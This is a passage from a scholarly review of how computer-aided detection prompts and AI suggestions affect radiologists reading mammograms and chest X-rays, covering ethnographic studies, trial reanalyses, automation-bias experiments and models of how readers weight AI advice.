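Procter and colleagues consider such a biography likely to be partial and inaccurate. A radiologist could use her knowledge of anatomy and of how X-rays produce an image to interpret a mammogram, but she had only the prompts she happened to have seen to help her interpret the tool. One radiologist was confused when a prompting tool marked only one or two places in a breast that had harmless calcium throughout. A little knowledge of the program's rules for grouping deposits would have explained the prompts. Users tended to assume that the software's interpretation of images was as sophisticated as their own, so they found its behaviour inconsistent when it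 was following simple rules.

A biography can also be risky even if it is right about most prompts. Marks at the film edge, for example, may nearly always be artefacts, so a reader who dismisses them will seldom be wrong but will also have few chances to discover an exception.

However, the paper infers the inaccuracy from how readers acquired their beliefs rather than measuring it. One could measure it by asking experienced users to predict where a tool will place its prompts on new mammograms and comparing the predictions with its output. This would show how well readers know the tool's visible behaviour, but not how well they can tell its correct prompts from its false ones.

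One proposal is to replace readers' private memories with a shared record of the cases the system had processed, how readers responded, and the outcomes as they became known. A reader puzzled by a prompt could look up similar cases and see whether the system had been right. If there were none, she would have some reason to treat the output with caution. The record would also help new readers, who have no experience with the system to draw on. However, the outcomes that matter most, the cancers that everyone missed, would be slow to appear in it.

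### Prompts as evidence

The designers of prompting tools intended a narrower use than the one the ethnographers saw. Hartswood and Procter explain the intended use with a classification of errors based on recordings of where radiologists look. In a search error, the reader's gaze never comes near enough to the cancer. In a detection error, she looks at it too briefly. In a classification error, she looks at it for long enough but judges it harmless. Prompts were supposed to reduce search and detection errors by making her look, not to help her classify what she saw.

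In the trial, readers did not always keep to this. One said of a spot in a woman with dense breasts that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Although the spot did not look like a mass, the reader said she would probably recall the woman, having seen the prompt. Others treated the absence of a prompt as evidence against recall.

*Human Factors in Computer-aided Mammography* (Hartswood, 1999) found the same with PROMAM. Readers often had difficulty understanding its prompts and used them however the case required. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes a later analysis by Alberdi in which a prompt made readers more likely to mark a lesion, as intended, but also to consider it suspicious.

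A tool that marked spots at random would be useless, so its developers have to make it distinguish to some extent between suspicious and harmless features. Its output therefore carries information about whether a woman has cancer, whatever the instructions are, and it would be too simple to call readers' use of that information misuse. Alberdi and colleagues add that because most mammograms had prompts, a mammogram without any was more informative than one with them.

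An invented example shows why. Suppose that a tool leaves 20% of healthy women's mammograms without any prompt, and 10% of those with cancer. The effect on the odds of cancer is then

no prompts: 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.5

at least one prompt: 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125

The absence of prompts halves the odds of cancer, while their presence raises them by only an eighth. A reader who feels reassured by an unmarked image is therefore reasoning correctly on average. But if the tool leaves 20% of the faintest cancers unmarked, the likelihood ratio for those cancers is 0.20 ÷ 0.20 = 1, and the absence of prompts is no evidence against them. Readers tend to look for extra evidence when an image is hard to interpret, which is when the average is least likely to apply.

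Alberdi and colleagues therefore doubt that it makes sense to tell readers to disregard missing prompts. Readers may be unable to do so, and it may be wrong to ask them to. The researchers suggest a procedure to help readers give the absence of prompts roughly the right weight. The example suggests that this weight would have to vary with the kind of abnormality the reader is unsure about.

### Whether better software would still need to explain itself

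All this happened with tools that produced a great many false prompts. Perhaps readers asked what a prompt meant only because prompts were so often meaningless, and would stop asking if the software were nearly always right. Procter and colleagues consider this objection and give three replies:

- A system's performance can differ between types of lesion, sets of data and clinical settings, and can drift over time. Users will find this difficult to detect if the system gives no account of its behaviour.
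- Radiologists understand that they have to show themselves trustworthy continually, in the course of their work.
- A system as good as a radiologist would still have to give accounts, because clinicians need them as material for explaining their own decisions.

The point about variation is correct, but a programme would detect drift more reliably from later diagnoses. An account can, however, expose an error in a single case. If a heatmap shows that a high score came from a fold of skin, the reader can see the error without waiting for the annual figures.

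The replies about trustworthiness and responsibility are stronger when a human reader makes the decision than when a screening programme lets software clear low-risk examinations that nobody reads. No reader then needs an account of those cases, but the programme would still have to justify the arrangement and answer to a woman whose cancer it missed.

Procter and colleagues say that the tool they observed failed to show improvements, and was never adopted, partly because it could not explain its behaviour. Their observations are consistent with this but do not establish it. The trial compared readers with and without prompts, and had no group whose prompts came with reasons. Alberdi and colleagues instead attribute the lack of an overall benefit to helpful and harmful effects that cancelled out. They also warn that an explanation facility could itself cause problems if designers could not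 make it reliable enough.

### Field studies of current AI

Researchers who have since observed radiologists using deep learning describe work that resembles repair. *Invisible to Machines* (Anichini, Natali and Cabitza, 2024) reports an 18-month study, in 2019 and 2020, of the use of two deep-learning tools for detecting abnormalities. The project covered chest X-rays and mammograms. The researchers interviewed senior and junior radiologists and watched some of them interpret images with and without a tool.

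To decide whether a visible anomaly was a sign of disease, the radiologists drew on the patient's circumstances and on experience that the software did not process. They also had to decide whether an automatic finding was right before they could use it. Anichini and colleagues call this invisible work, because evaluations that compare the accuracy of humans and machines leave it out. The tools did not always clash with the radiologists' standards, and in some contexts radiologists came to trust them.

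The practice also appears when people learn new software. Prior, Depeursinge and colleagues filmed teaching sessions with QuantImage, a platform for radiomics, which derives numerical measurements from medical images. In their 2026 conference abstract, they describe how teachers and students worked to make the tool intelligible and treated it partly as a participant in the interaction. Unlike readers in a clinic, however, the teachers and students did not have patients waiting.

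Other recent fieldwork is mostly about whether radiology departments use AI at all. Gitau, Yaseen and colleagues, in *Towards clinically useful AI radiology practices*, studied chest X-ray work at nine sites in Denmark and Kenya and found that AI use in radiology remains low, often because the available tools do not fit the problems staff face. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, likewise study departments' adoption of AI. Close observation of screening readers using the latest systems seems scarce. The claim that these readers repair a score of 85 as their predecessors repaired a prompt is plausible, but it rests largely on studies of older tools and other kinds of image.

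### Errors that an observer cannot count

Hartswood argued for watching readers because researchers who only count correct decisions are likely to blame a disappointing result on the software's accuracy. They may never consider that readers misunderstood the prompts or used them for something else. Observation revealed both possibilities, but it is much less suited to measuring how often either leads to a missed cancer.

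One obstacle to observing readers at work is that cancer is rare. In 20 ordinary sessions of 100 mammograms each, about 22 of the 2,000 women would have cancer at the Dutch rate, and a tool that marks 90% of cancers would miss about two of them. An observer would therefore have about two chances to see a missing prompt mislead a reader, and would not know at the time which cases they were. The trial's test cases included many more cancers, but that can change how readers behave. Alberdi and colleagues add that readers in the trial worked alone and lacked some of the information that would usually help them interpret a prompt, such as earlier mammograms.

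Observation can also miss the effect of a missing prompt, because a reader with no prompt to talk about may finish a little sooner and say nothing. Even when a reader does speak, she cannot be sure what she would have done otherwise, so the reader who said she would have let the case go without the prompt was guessing.

Hospital records can show how often radiologists reject a computer's findings, but not why. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others hardly any, so an ethnographer who observed two or three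 of them could have reached very different conclusions depending on which ones they were.

The fall from 30% to 12% might mean that radiologists had learned which flags to believe or had stopped questioning them. The developer may also have improved the software. Follow-up scans do not show which explanation is right. Where radiologists had diagnosed an embolism and the AI had not, both found none in 54% of the scans taken within the next 30 days. Many of those diagnoses may have been mistaken, but treatment could also have cleared some of the clots. An observer could at least have noted whether radiologists in the second year still examined the flagged artery before agreeing with the AI.

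## Experiments with the older prompting tools

Ethnographers could see prompts influence readers' decisions, but they could not count how many cancers readers found or missed because of the prompts. Researchers in the British trial of the R2 ImageChecker, where the ethnographers made some of their observations, could count them because they knew from the start which women had cancer. The software is now obsolete, but the trial and the studies that grew out of it were among the first to measure how a tool's mistakes affect the people who read mammograms with it.

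### A trial with no average effect

*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) describes the trial, which began in 2001 at five English screening centres. The national Health Technology Assessment programme funded it. One practical question was whether a radiographer using the tool could replace a radiologist as second reader.

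Fifty readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) judged the mammograms of 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer. Screening had found 40 of these cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers, and a panel that reviewed the earlier films concluded that readers should have caught them.

Every reader examined all the cases twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart, so that her results with prompts could be compared with her own results without them. In the sessions with prompts, she was supposed to examine the films in the normal way before looking at a paper printout with the tool's marks.

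On average, the prompts made almost no difference. Readers missed 24.7% of cancers without prompts and 24.2% with them, and recalled about 18% of healthy women either way.

Taylor and colleagues then assembled a new set of cases with 44 cancers, all previously missed by a reader, and gave preference to cancers that the tool marked. Among the 35 readers, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and specificity from 86% to 87%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.4, so the experiment did not rule out a useful benefit, but it found no large one even with cases that favoured the tool. An economic analysis of both experiments concluded that prompting would raise the cost of screening.

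Alberdi and colleagues obtained the raw data from the first experiment and found that the simplest explanation, that readers ignored the prompts, was wrong.

### What perfect use of the prompts would have achieved

The researchers divided the cancers according to whether the tool had marked them. They counted a cancer as missed if the tool placed no prompts on the mammogram or placed them only in other spots. By this standard, the tool missed 15 of the 60 cancers.

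| | Misses by readers without prompts | Misses by readers with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the tool marked | 314 of 2,246 (14.0%) | 279 of 2,245 (12.4%) |
| Cancers the tool missed | 427 of 748 (57.1%) | 445 of 749 (59.4%) |
| All cancers | 741 of 2,994 (24.7%) | 724 of 2,994 (24.2%) |

If readers had recalled every woman whose cancer the tool marked, as well as every woman with cancer they would have recalled without it, they would have avoided the 314 misses in the first row, leaving only the 427 in the second. The miss rate would have dropped from 24.7% to 14.3%.

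Readers with prompts still decided against recall 279 times when the printout had a mark on the cancer. Calling this careless would be unfair, because the tool had also put at least one mark on the mammograms of 99 of the 120 healthy women, and nothing about a mark showed whether it was correct. A reader who recalled every marked woman would have reached the ideal figure for cancers, but would also have recalled most of the healthy women. The 14.3% is therefore an upper limit on what the prompts could have contributed, and no reader could have come close to it without some way of telling correct prompts from false ones.

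### Cancers that are hard for both reader and tool

The table also shows why the ceiling was no better than 14.3%. Readers without prompts missed 14% of the cancers that the tool marked but 57% of those that it missed. The tool's output could not have misled them, because they had not seen it in these sessions; the same cancers were hard for both the readers and the tool.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, had borrowed a way of describing this from the engineering of backup systems. If two components can each catch a problem, the chance that both fail is

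P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the failures of the tool and the readers are unrelated, and positive if the two tend to fail on the same cases. In the trial, the tool missed 25% of the cancers and unaided readers missed 24.7%. If their failures had been unrelated, the share of cancers missed by both would have been about 6.2%. It was 14.3%, so the covariance was about 8 percentage points.

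A tool with the same sensitivity, but with mistakes unrelated to the readers', would have lowered the ceiling from 14.3% to 6.2%. The researchers therefore suggested that designers tune software for the cancers people tend to miss, even if its average accuracy did not improve. A tool that imitates a skilled reader is likely to be good at finding the cancers that skilled readers already find.

### Whether the prompts changed decisions

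To find out how the prompts affected readers, Alberdi and colleagues looked at the 422 pairs of decisions, out of 2,988, in which the same reader made different decisions about the same cancer in the two sessions.

| | Decision worse with prompts | Decision better with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the tool marked | 113 | 147 |
| Cancers the tool missed | 89 | 73 |

If people had changed their minds only because they often do so on seeing a difficult image again, changes for the worse and for the better should have been about equally common in both rows. Instead, there were 113 changes for the worse and 147 for the better (odds of 0.77) when the tool had marked the cancer, and 89 for the worse and 73 for the better (odds of 1.22) when the tool had missed it. (The article misprints the 0.77 as 0.73.) The odds ratio is 1.58, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about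 2.7% of the time.

That figure probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The test treats all 422 changes as independent, although the 162 in the second row come from only 15 cancers, and one odd case could account for many of them. When the researchers compared whole cases instead of single decisions, the result was only just significant (p = 0.045).

The pattern was much clearer for healthy women. When the tool left their mammograms unmarked, the false recall rate fell from 15.5% without the tool to 9.7% with it. Readers evidently took the lack of marks as a sign that nothing was wrong, which was correct for these women.

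The counts only partly support the view of Alberdi and colleagues that helpful and harmful effects cancelled out. Improvements outnumbered deteriorations by 34 on marked cancers, and deteriorations outnumbered improvements by 16 on missed cancers, so the harm cancelled about half of the benefit. Even without the harm, readers would have gained only about one percentage point of the ten theoretically available. The average effect was disappointing mainly because readers so often rejected correct prompts.

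### Recalling the right woman for the wrong spot

In such a trial, a recall counts as correct if the woman has cancer, even if the reader was worried about a harmless spot in the other breast. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the paper forms on which readers had marked what they found suspicious. For the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall, they traced the marks onto transparencies and compared them with the cancer locations identified by an expert radiologist.

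About 13.5% of the recalls were for something other than the cancer. There were 196 such recalls both with and without prompts, so the tool did not cause the problem. Some of these women would presumably have had their cancers found at the follow-up appointment, but others might have had a biopsy in the wrong place. The sensitivities measured in the trial therefore overstate how often readers found the tumour.

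The closer analysis supports the earlier one. With prompts, readers became 2 percentage points more likely to judge a correctly marked cancer suspicious, and 3.7 points less likely to judge an unmarked cancer suspicious. False prompts had a larger effect than true ones. They raised the chance that a reader would find a harmless spot suspicious by 4.9 points, while true prompts raised the chance for cancers by 2.8 points. This may partly be because readers had already noticed many of the cancers by themselves, which left less room for change.

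### A test set full of the tool's misses

The trial included too few cancers that the tool had missed to show reliably how such misses affect readers. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. Of those 30, the tool had marked the cancer in only ten, had marked only other areas in 11, and had marked nothing in nine. The researchers kept the set as similar as they could to those of the trial, so that readers would not notice that the tool was performing much worse.

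Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with prompts. The researchers had only wanted to estimate how often people make mistakes when the tool does, and had not planned a comparison group. But the readers found 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% when they had used prompts in the trial. Either the tool was misleading them or the new cancers were exceptionally hard to detect.

To find out, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without prompts. Six of the most experienced readers then looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were. On their advice, the researchers set aside six cancers as probably undetectable on a mammogram. The results for the other 24 were as follows.

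| Recalled by readers | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers the tool marked | 81% | 90% |
| 9 cancers where it marked only other spots | 55% | 67% |
| 5 cancers where it marked nothing | 33% | 54% |
| All 24 cancers | 61% | 73% |

The differences in the last three rows were statistically significant, and the difference for marked cancers was not.

The gap was wider before the six cancers were set aside, when readers averaged 52% with prompts and 68% without. The averages also imply that readers without prompts had recalled nearly half of the supposedly undetectable cancers, while readers with prompts had recalled about one in six. Some of the six may have been visible after all, or readers may have recalled these women for other reasons, since most of the images were of poor quality and showed dense breasts.

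Only ten of the 20 readers with prompts returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought that the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, although that proportion had risen from about a quarter to two thirds. Five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. These readers judged the tool by its false alarms and did not notice its misses, as the model of trust with hidden errors would predict.

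### How much the comparison can prove

The obvious weakness of this experiment is that the two groups had different readers. The researchers thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. The groups had similar experience, but 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without.

The two groups of readers may have differed from the start. Readers without prompts also did better on the cancers that the tool had marked, where prompts should have helped the other group, and they recalled more healthy women, 14% against 10%. They may have been people who recall more readily. If that explains the nine-point gap on marked cancers, then the missing prompts explain only about 12 of the 21 points on unmarked cancers. Or the tool may have made readers less alert in general, in which case it could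 account for all 21 points. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

The choice of readers is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In the trial, the same people recalled fewer healthy women when the tool left an image unmarked, so a lack of marks does reduce recalls. The follow-up shows the same pattern for women with and without cancer. On unmarked images, readers with the tool recalled 6% of healthy women and 33% of women with cancer, while readers without it recalled 12% and 54%. In terms of signal detection theory, this looks mostly like a higher threshold for recall, with little loss of ability to tell cancer from normal tissue.

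Alberdi and colleagues also point to two American experiments in which the same radiologists read with and without prompts. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, and found that prompts made them more likely to catch visible cancers the software marked and less likely to catch those it did not. Zheng and colleagues showed seven radiologists the same images with prompts of varying accuracy, and found that they missed more of the cancers in unmarked areas when the prompts were less accurate. Because the readers and images stayed the same, this is stronger evidence than the British follow-up that the prompts themselves were responsible, although seven is a small number of readers.

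The size of the effect is much less certain, because the 33% and 54% come from five unmarked cancers, too few to represent all the cancers that such a tool misses.

### The reader and the tool as one system

To predict what a tool will do elsewhere, one needs to know how often it fails and how readers perform when it does. Strigini and colleagues combined these in a formula:

P(miss) = P(tool right) × P(reader misses, given tool right) + P(tool wrong) × P(reader misses, given tool wrong)

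"Tool right" here means that the tool marked the cancer. The same effect on readers can be good or bad overall, as an invented example shows. Suppose that prompts cut misses from 15% to 10% for cancers the tool marks, but that the lack of a correct prompt raises misses from 60% to 80% for cancers it doesn't mark.

| Tool's sensitivity | Cancers missed without prompts | Cancers missed with prompts |
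|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 60% = 19.5% | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17% |
| 80% | 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 60% = 24% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24% |
| 70% | 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 60% = 28.5% | 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31% |

The harm from each cancer the tool misses is four times the benefit from each one it marks, so it has to mark at least four cancers for every one it misses to avoid net harm. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% is therefore worth having, while one with a sensitivity of 70% does harm. At 80%, a trial would show no average effect, even though the tool would help some women and harm others.

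The example assumes that readers behave the same way whatever the tool's sensitivity. Strigini and colleagues admit that people might become less attentive as a tool improves, but they think readers of screening mammograms see so few cancers that they may not notice a change in how many the tool misses. The questionnaires from the follow-up suggest they were right, at least over a single session.

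The formula also implies a limit to how far better software can reduce misses. Even if a tool marked every cancer, readers would still miss some of them, 10% in the example. Only a change in how readers respond to correct prompts could reduce that figure.

Strigini and colleagues measure how closely readers' results follow the tool's by subtracting the readers' miss rate when the tool is right from their miss rate when it is wrong. In the trial, this index was 59.4% minus 12.4%, or 47 percentage points. The researchers warn that a high index does not necessarily mean that readers depended on the tool, because it can also arise when some cancers are hard for both reader and tool to detect. For readers who saw no prompts, the difference was already 43 points, so only about four of the 47 points can be due to the tool. Anyone who studied only readers with prompts would have greatly overestimated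 their dependence on it.

The index is more useful when calculated separately for different kinds of cancer. In the researchers' invented example, nine in ten cancers are easy, and the tool misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. A mistake by the tool raises the reader's miss rate from 14% to 18% for easy cancers, but from 40% to 90% for difficult ones. Together, reader and tool miss 18.9% of all cancers. Making the tool ten times less likely to miss easy cancers would reduce this only to 18.7%. The same improvement for difficult cancers would reduce it to 17.1%, even though they are a tenth of the total.

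All this departs from the tool's intended use, in which a reader never withdraws a suspicion because a prompt is absent. Used that way, the tool cannot make her miss a cancer that she would have found without it. Strigini and colleagues also modelled this intended use, but rejected the model as a basis for prediction. They could not be sure that finding something and judging it are separate steps in a reader's mind, or that she judges a spot in the same way whether she noticed it herself or the tool marked it. The later experiments suggest that this caution was justified.

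### Which readers the prompts helped or hindered

Averages over 50 readers could also conceal differences between them. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, returned to the trial data once more to look for these. They scored each reader's ability without prompts as

ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalled women at random would score 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They then estimated how the effect of prompts varied with the reader's ability and the cancer's difficulty.

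The 44 readers with lower scores had a sensitivity 1.6 percentage points higher with prompts on the 45 easier cancers (confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six best readers' sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points with prompts (confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The tool had marked only four of these 15.

The result is surprising, since one might expect the most skilled readers to be the best protected against a tool's mistakes, but it rests on very little data. Six readers judging 15 cancers made 90 decisions, and the drop of 14.5 points amounts to about 13 of them. The researchers also set the cutoffs between better and worse readers, and between easy and difficult cancers, after looking at the results, which is why they call the analysis exploratory.

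Luck may account for part of the drop. Readers who do best in one session have usually been a little lucky and tend to do less well in the next, with or without a tool. Without prompts, the six best readers found 40% of the difficult cancers and the other 44 found 29%. If that lead had been pure luck, the six readers' rate would have fallen by about 11 percentage points anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this influenced their findings much, because readers' ability scores were not significantly related to their sensitivity. That is weak evidence, because the study had only 50 readers and the p-value was 0.08.

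The 2008 analysis of individual spots provides a better answer because the researchers scored readers on their results from both sessions together, which should remove most of this bias. They still found that prompts made the best 10% to 20% of readers more likely to misjudge moderately difficult cancers that the tool had marked correctly. They suggest that the prompts may mostly distract such readers. Both analyses use the same trial, so the second is not a replication.

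Alberdi and colleagues mention an experiment from outside medicine that offers some support, in which Galletta and colleagues tested spelling and grammar software. When the software failed to flag an error, it harmed the performance of people with strong verbal skills more than that of people with weaker ones. Skilled people have more correct judgements to lose, so it is plausible that a tool's misses can hurt good readers more than others, but the 14.5 points should not be taken as an estimate of how much.

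### Prompts compared with help in judging a spot

Readers in the trial rejected many correct prompts, and the ethnographers had found that readers treated prompts as evidence about what a spot was. Both findings suggest that readers wanted help judging what they saw more than help noticing it. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013) describes an experiment that compared the two kinds of help for one type of abnormality, malignant masses. Readers either received prompts in the usual way or used the software interactively to help them decide about suspicious areas.

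The researchers scored how well readers found and correctly located the masses, with higher scores being better. Readers scored 0.57 without help, no better with prompts, and 0.62 when they used the software interactively, a statistically significant improvement over unaided reading. Software designed to influence a reader's judgement can also mislead the reader more directly than a prompt could. The experiment measured only average performance, which does not show what happened when the software was wrong.

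## Experiments with AI suggestions that are wrong

The follow-up to the R2 ImageChecker trial compared two different groups of readers and included only five cancers on wholly unmarked images. Researchers have since found two more direct ways to measure how a machine's mistakes affect readers. They can make up the machine's advice, which lets them decide when it is wrong, or run a real AI system on old mammograms and collect its mistakes.

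### Ten right answers, then some wrong ones

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is a standard scale on which 1 means nothing to report and 5 means cancer is very likely, and the category helps doctors decide what happens to the woman next. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

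| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the first ten mammograms were meant to make the system credible. Suppose a reader starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely. If she recognises ten suggestions in a row as right, she should expect the next one to be right with a probability of 11/12, or about 92%. In fact, only 70% of the next 40 were right. Ten cases are a short record, since a system that errs a quarter of the time still has a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right. But a reader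 who trusted this system was responding sensibly to evidence that the researchers had arranged to mislead her.

According to the review, the experiment has strong internal validity, partly because it compares readers with themselves. The comparison shows that the suggestions mattered a great deal, but not how much harm the wrong ones did, because the radiologists read all 50 mammograms with suggestions. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. If they would have rated only 30% correctly, right suggestions raised it by 50 points and wrong ones lowered it by 10.

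Counting how often people agree with wrong advice doesn't show how often the advice caused their mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This measure would include trainees who would have made the same mistake alone.

Experience seems to help most against false alarms. When the suggested category was too high, Dratsch and colleagues' measure of how far readers followed it was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for the very experienced. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found something similar when an AI marked harmless features of brain arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable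 without the AI but only 7 with it, while very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable both times. That study had only nine readers, and neither result is much evidence about cancers that an AI misses.

### A real system's misses

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, on such cancers. The readers judged 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they judged the same 60 with a commercial AI system from Lunit, which scored suspicious areas from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more.

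The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It had correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers and missed 14, and it had wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy women, so it was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. They used biopsy results or three years of follow-up to establish who had cancer.

| | Median reader without AI | Median reader with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | recalled 71% | recalled 39% |
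| 14 healthy women the AI marked | passed 21% as normal | passed 39% as normal |

The median reader caught about ten of the 14 missed cancers alone and five or six with the AI. The same people read the same images both times, unlike in the R2 follow-up, but everyone read without the AI first. Anything else that made readers recall fewer women the second time, such as remembering that the set had looked odd, would make the AI's effect look larger.

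In the second row, readers recalled fewer healthy women with the AI than without it, even though the AI had marked these women's mammograms. This is puzzling if readers simply follow the AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the radiologist Paola Clauser credits experienced readers with good judgement about false prompts. But the readers may instead have been following the AI's scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman whose images had three AI marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on her mammogram without the AI, and only two did with it.

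The study counts those marks as a false alarm, but a score of 35 is not very high for Lunit's software. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) also used a Lunit system and treated only examinations that scored at least 40 as positive, because at that threshold the software correctly cleared healthy women as often as the average screening radiologist does. A reader who sees a 35 and relaxes may be deferring to the AI. If so, low scores reassured readers about both healthy women and women with cancer, and the reassurance did harm only when the woman had cancer.

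### Whether readers looked at the cancers

A reader who misses a cancer when using the AI may never have looked at it, or may have looked and judged it harmless. Researchers can in principle distinguish these cases by tracking readers' eyes. Taib and colleagues measured fixations, which are pauses of the gaze on one spot. For cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. For healthy women whose mammograms the AI had marked, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it.

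Taib, quoted by Hall, takes this to mean that readers searched less and so missed lesions. Filippo Pesapane, in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, goes further, saying that the eye tracking explained the mechanism.

The differences are statistically significant but very small. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without prompts. Over that time, 0.47 fixations per second makes just under 12 fixations and 0.44 makes 11. Losing less than one fixation could make a reader miss the cancer only if that fixation would have landed on it. The rate doesn't show where readers looked, so it is equally compatible with readers having looked at the tumour and dismissed it. Comparing how long readers looked at each missed tumour with and without the AI would distinguish between these explanations. Because recalls fell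 greatly and fixations only slightly, changed judgement probably accounts for at least part of the effect.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an experiment led by Jessie Gommers, measured where radiologists looked, but with an AI that made its usual proportion of errors. The radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. On average, they distinguished women with cancer from those without it better when they used the AI. They spent 5.4 seconds looking at the lesion region, compared with 4.4 without the AI, and their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, as AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports. Gommers told RSNA, in *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, that a low AI score probably reassured radiologists and let them move faster through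 clearly normal cases.

A narrower search can therefore go with better average results, but it puts women at risk when their cancers lie where the AI detected nothing. The narrowing may depend on the task or the display. In a small chest X-ray study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists took longer with the machine's marks on screen, and their gaze changed differently from that of Gommers's readers.

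### Radiologists who gave an AI too little weight

The largest experiment on the subject found that radiologists rely on AI too little, whereas the evidence described so far suggests they rely on it too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists judge old chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists estimated the probability that each possible abnormality was present. Few chest diseases have a definitive test, so the researchers compared these estimates with the pooled opinion of five specialists.

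The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions but became no more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make their estimates more accurate. The average effect of the AI hid both gains and losses: its predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and reduced their accuracy when the AI was unsure. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were confident that there was no abnormality less accurate. These confident radiologists were right more often than not.

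To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist combines the AI's prediction with her own view:

log(her odds with the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(her odds alone)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's prediction (b) and their own assessment (d). The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's prediction much less weight than their own assessment.

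The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as new evidence, although they had already taken part of it into account when they looked at the same X-ray. The best-fitting version of the model was one in which they ignore this overlap. In a version that assumes they allow for it, the AI's weight rises to 0.53, still only about half the weight of their own view.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance in the same reader

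The two mistakes together explain how one reader can rely on a machine both too much and too little. In the invented cases below, the reader gives the AI a weight of 0.26 and her own view a weight of 1, and acts if she thinks the probability of disease is above 30%.

| Case | Her estimate alone | AI's evidence taken by itself | What it adds to what she knows | Correct estimate | Her estimate with the AI |
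|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI picks up something she overlooked | 10% | 20 times the odds | 20 times | 69% | 19% |
| The AI reacts to a shadow she has already considered | 20% | 10 times the odds | nothing | 20% | 31% |
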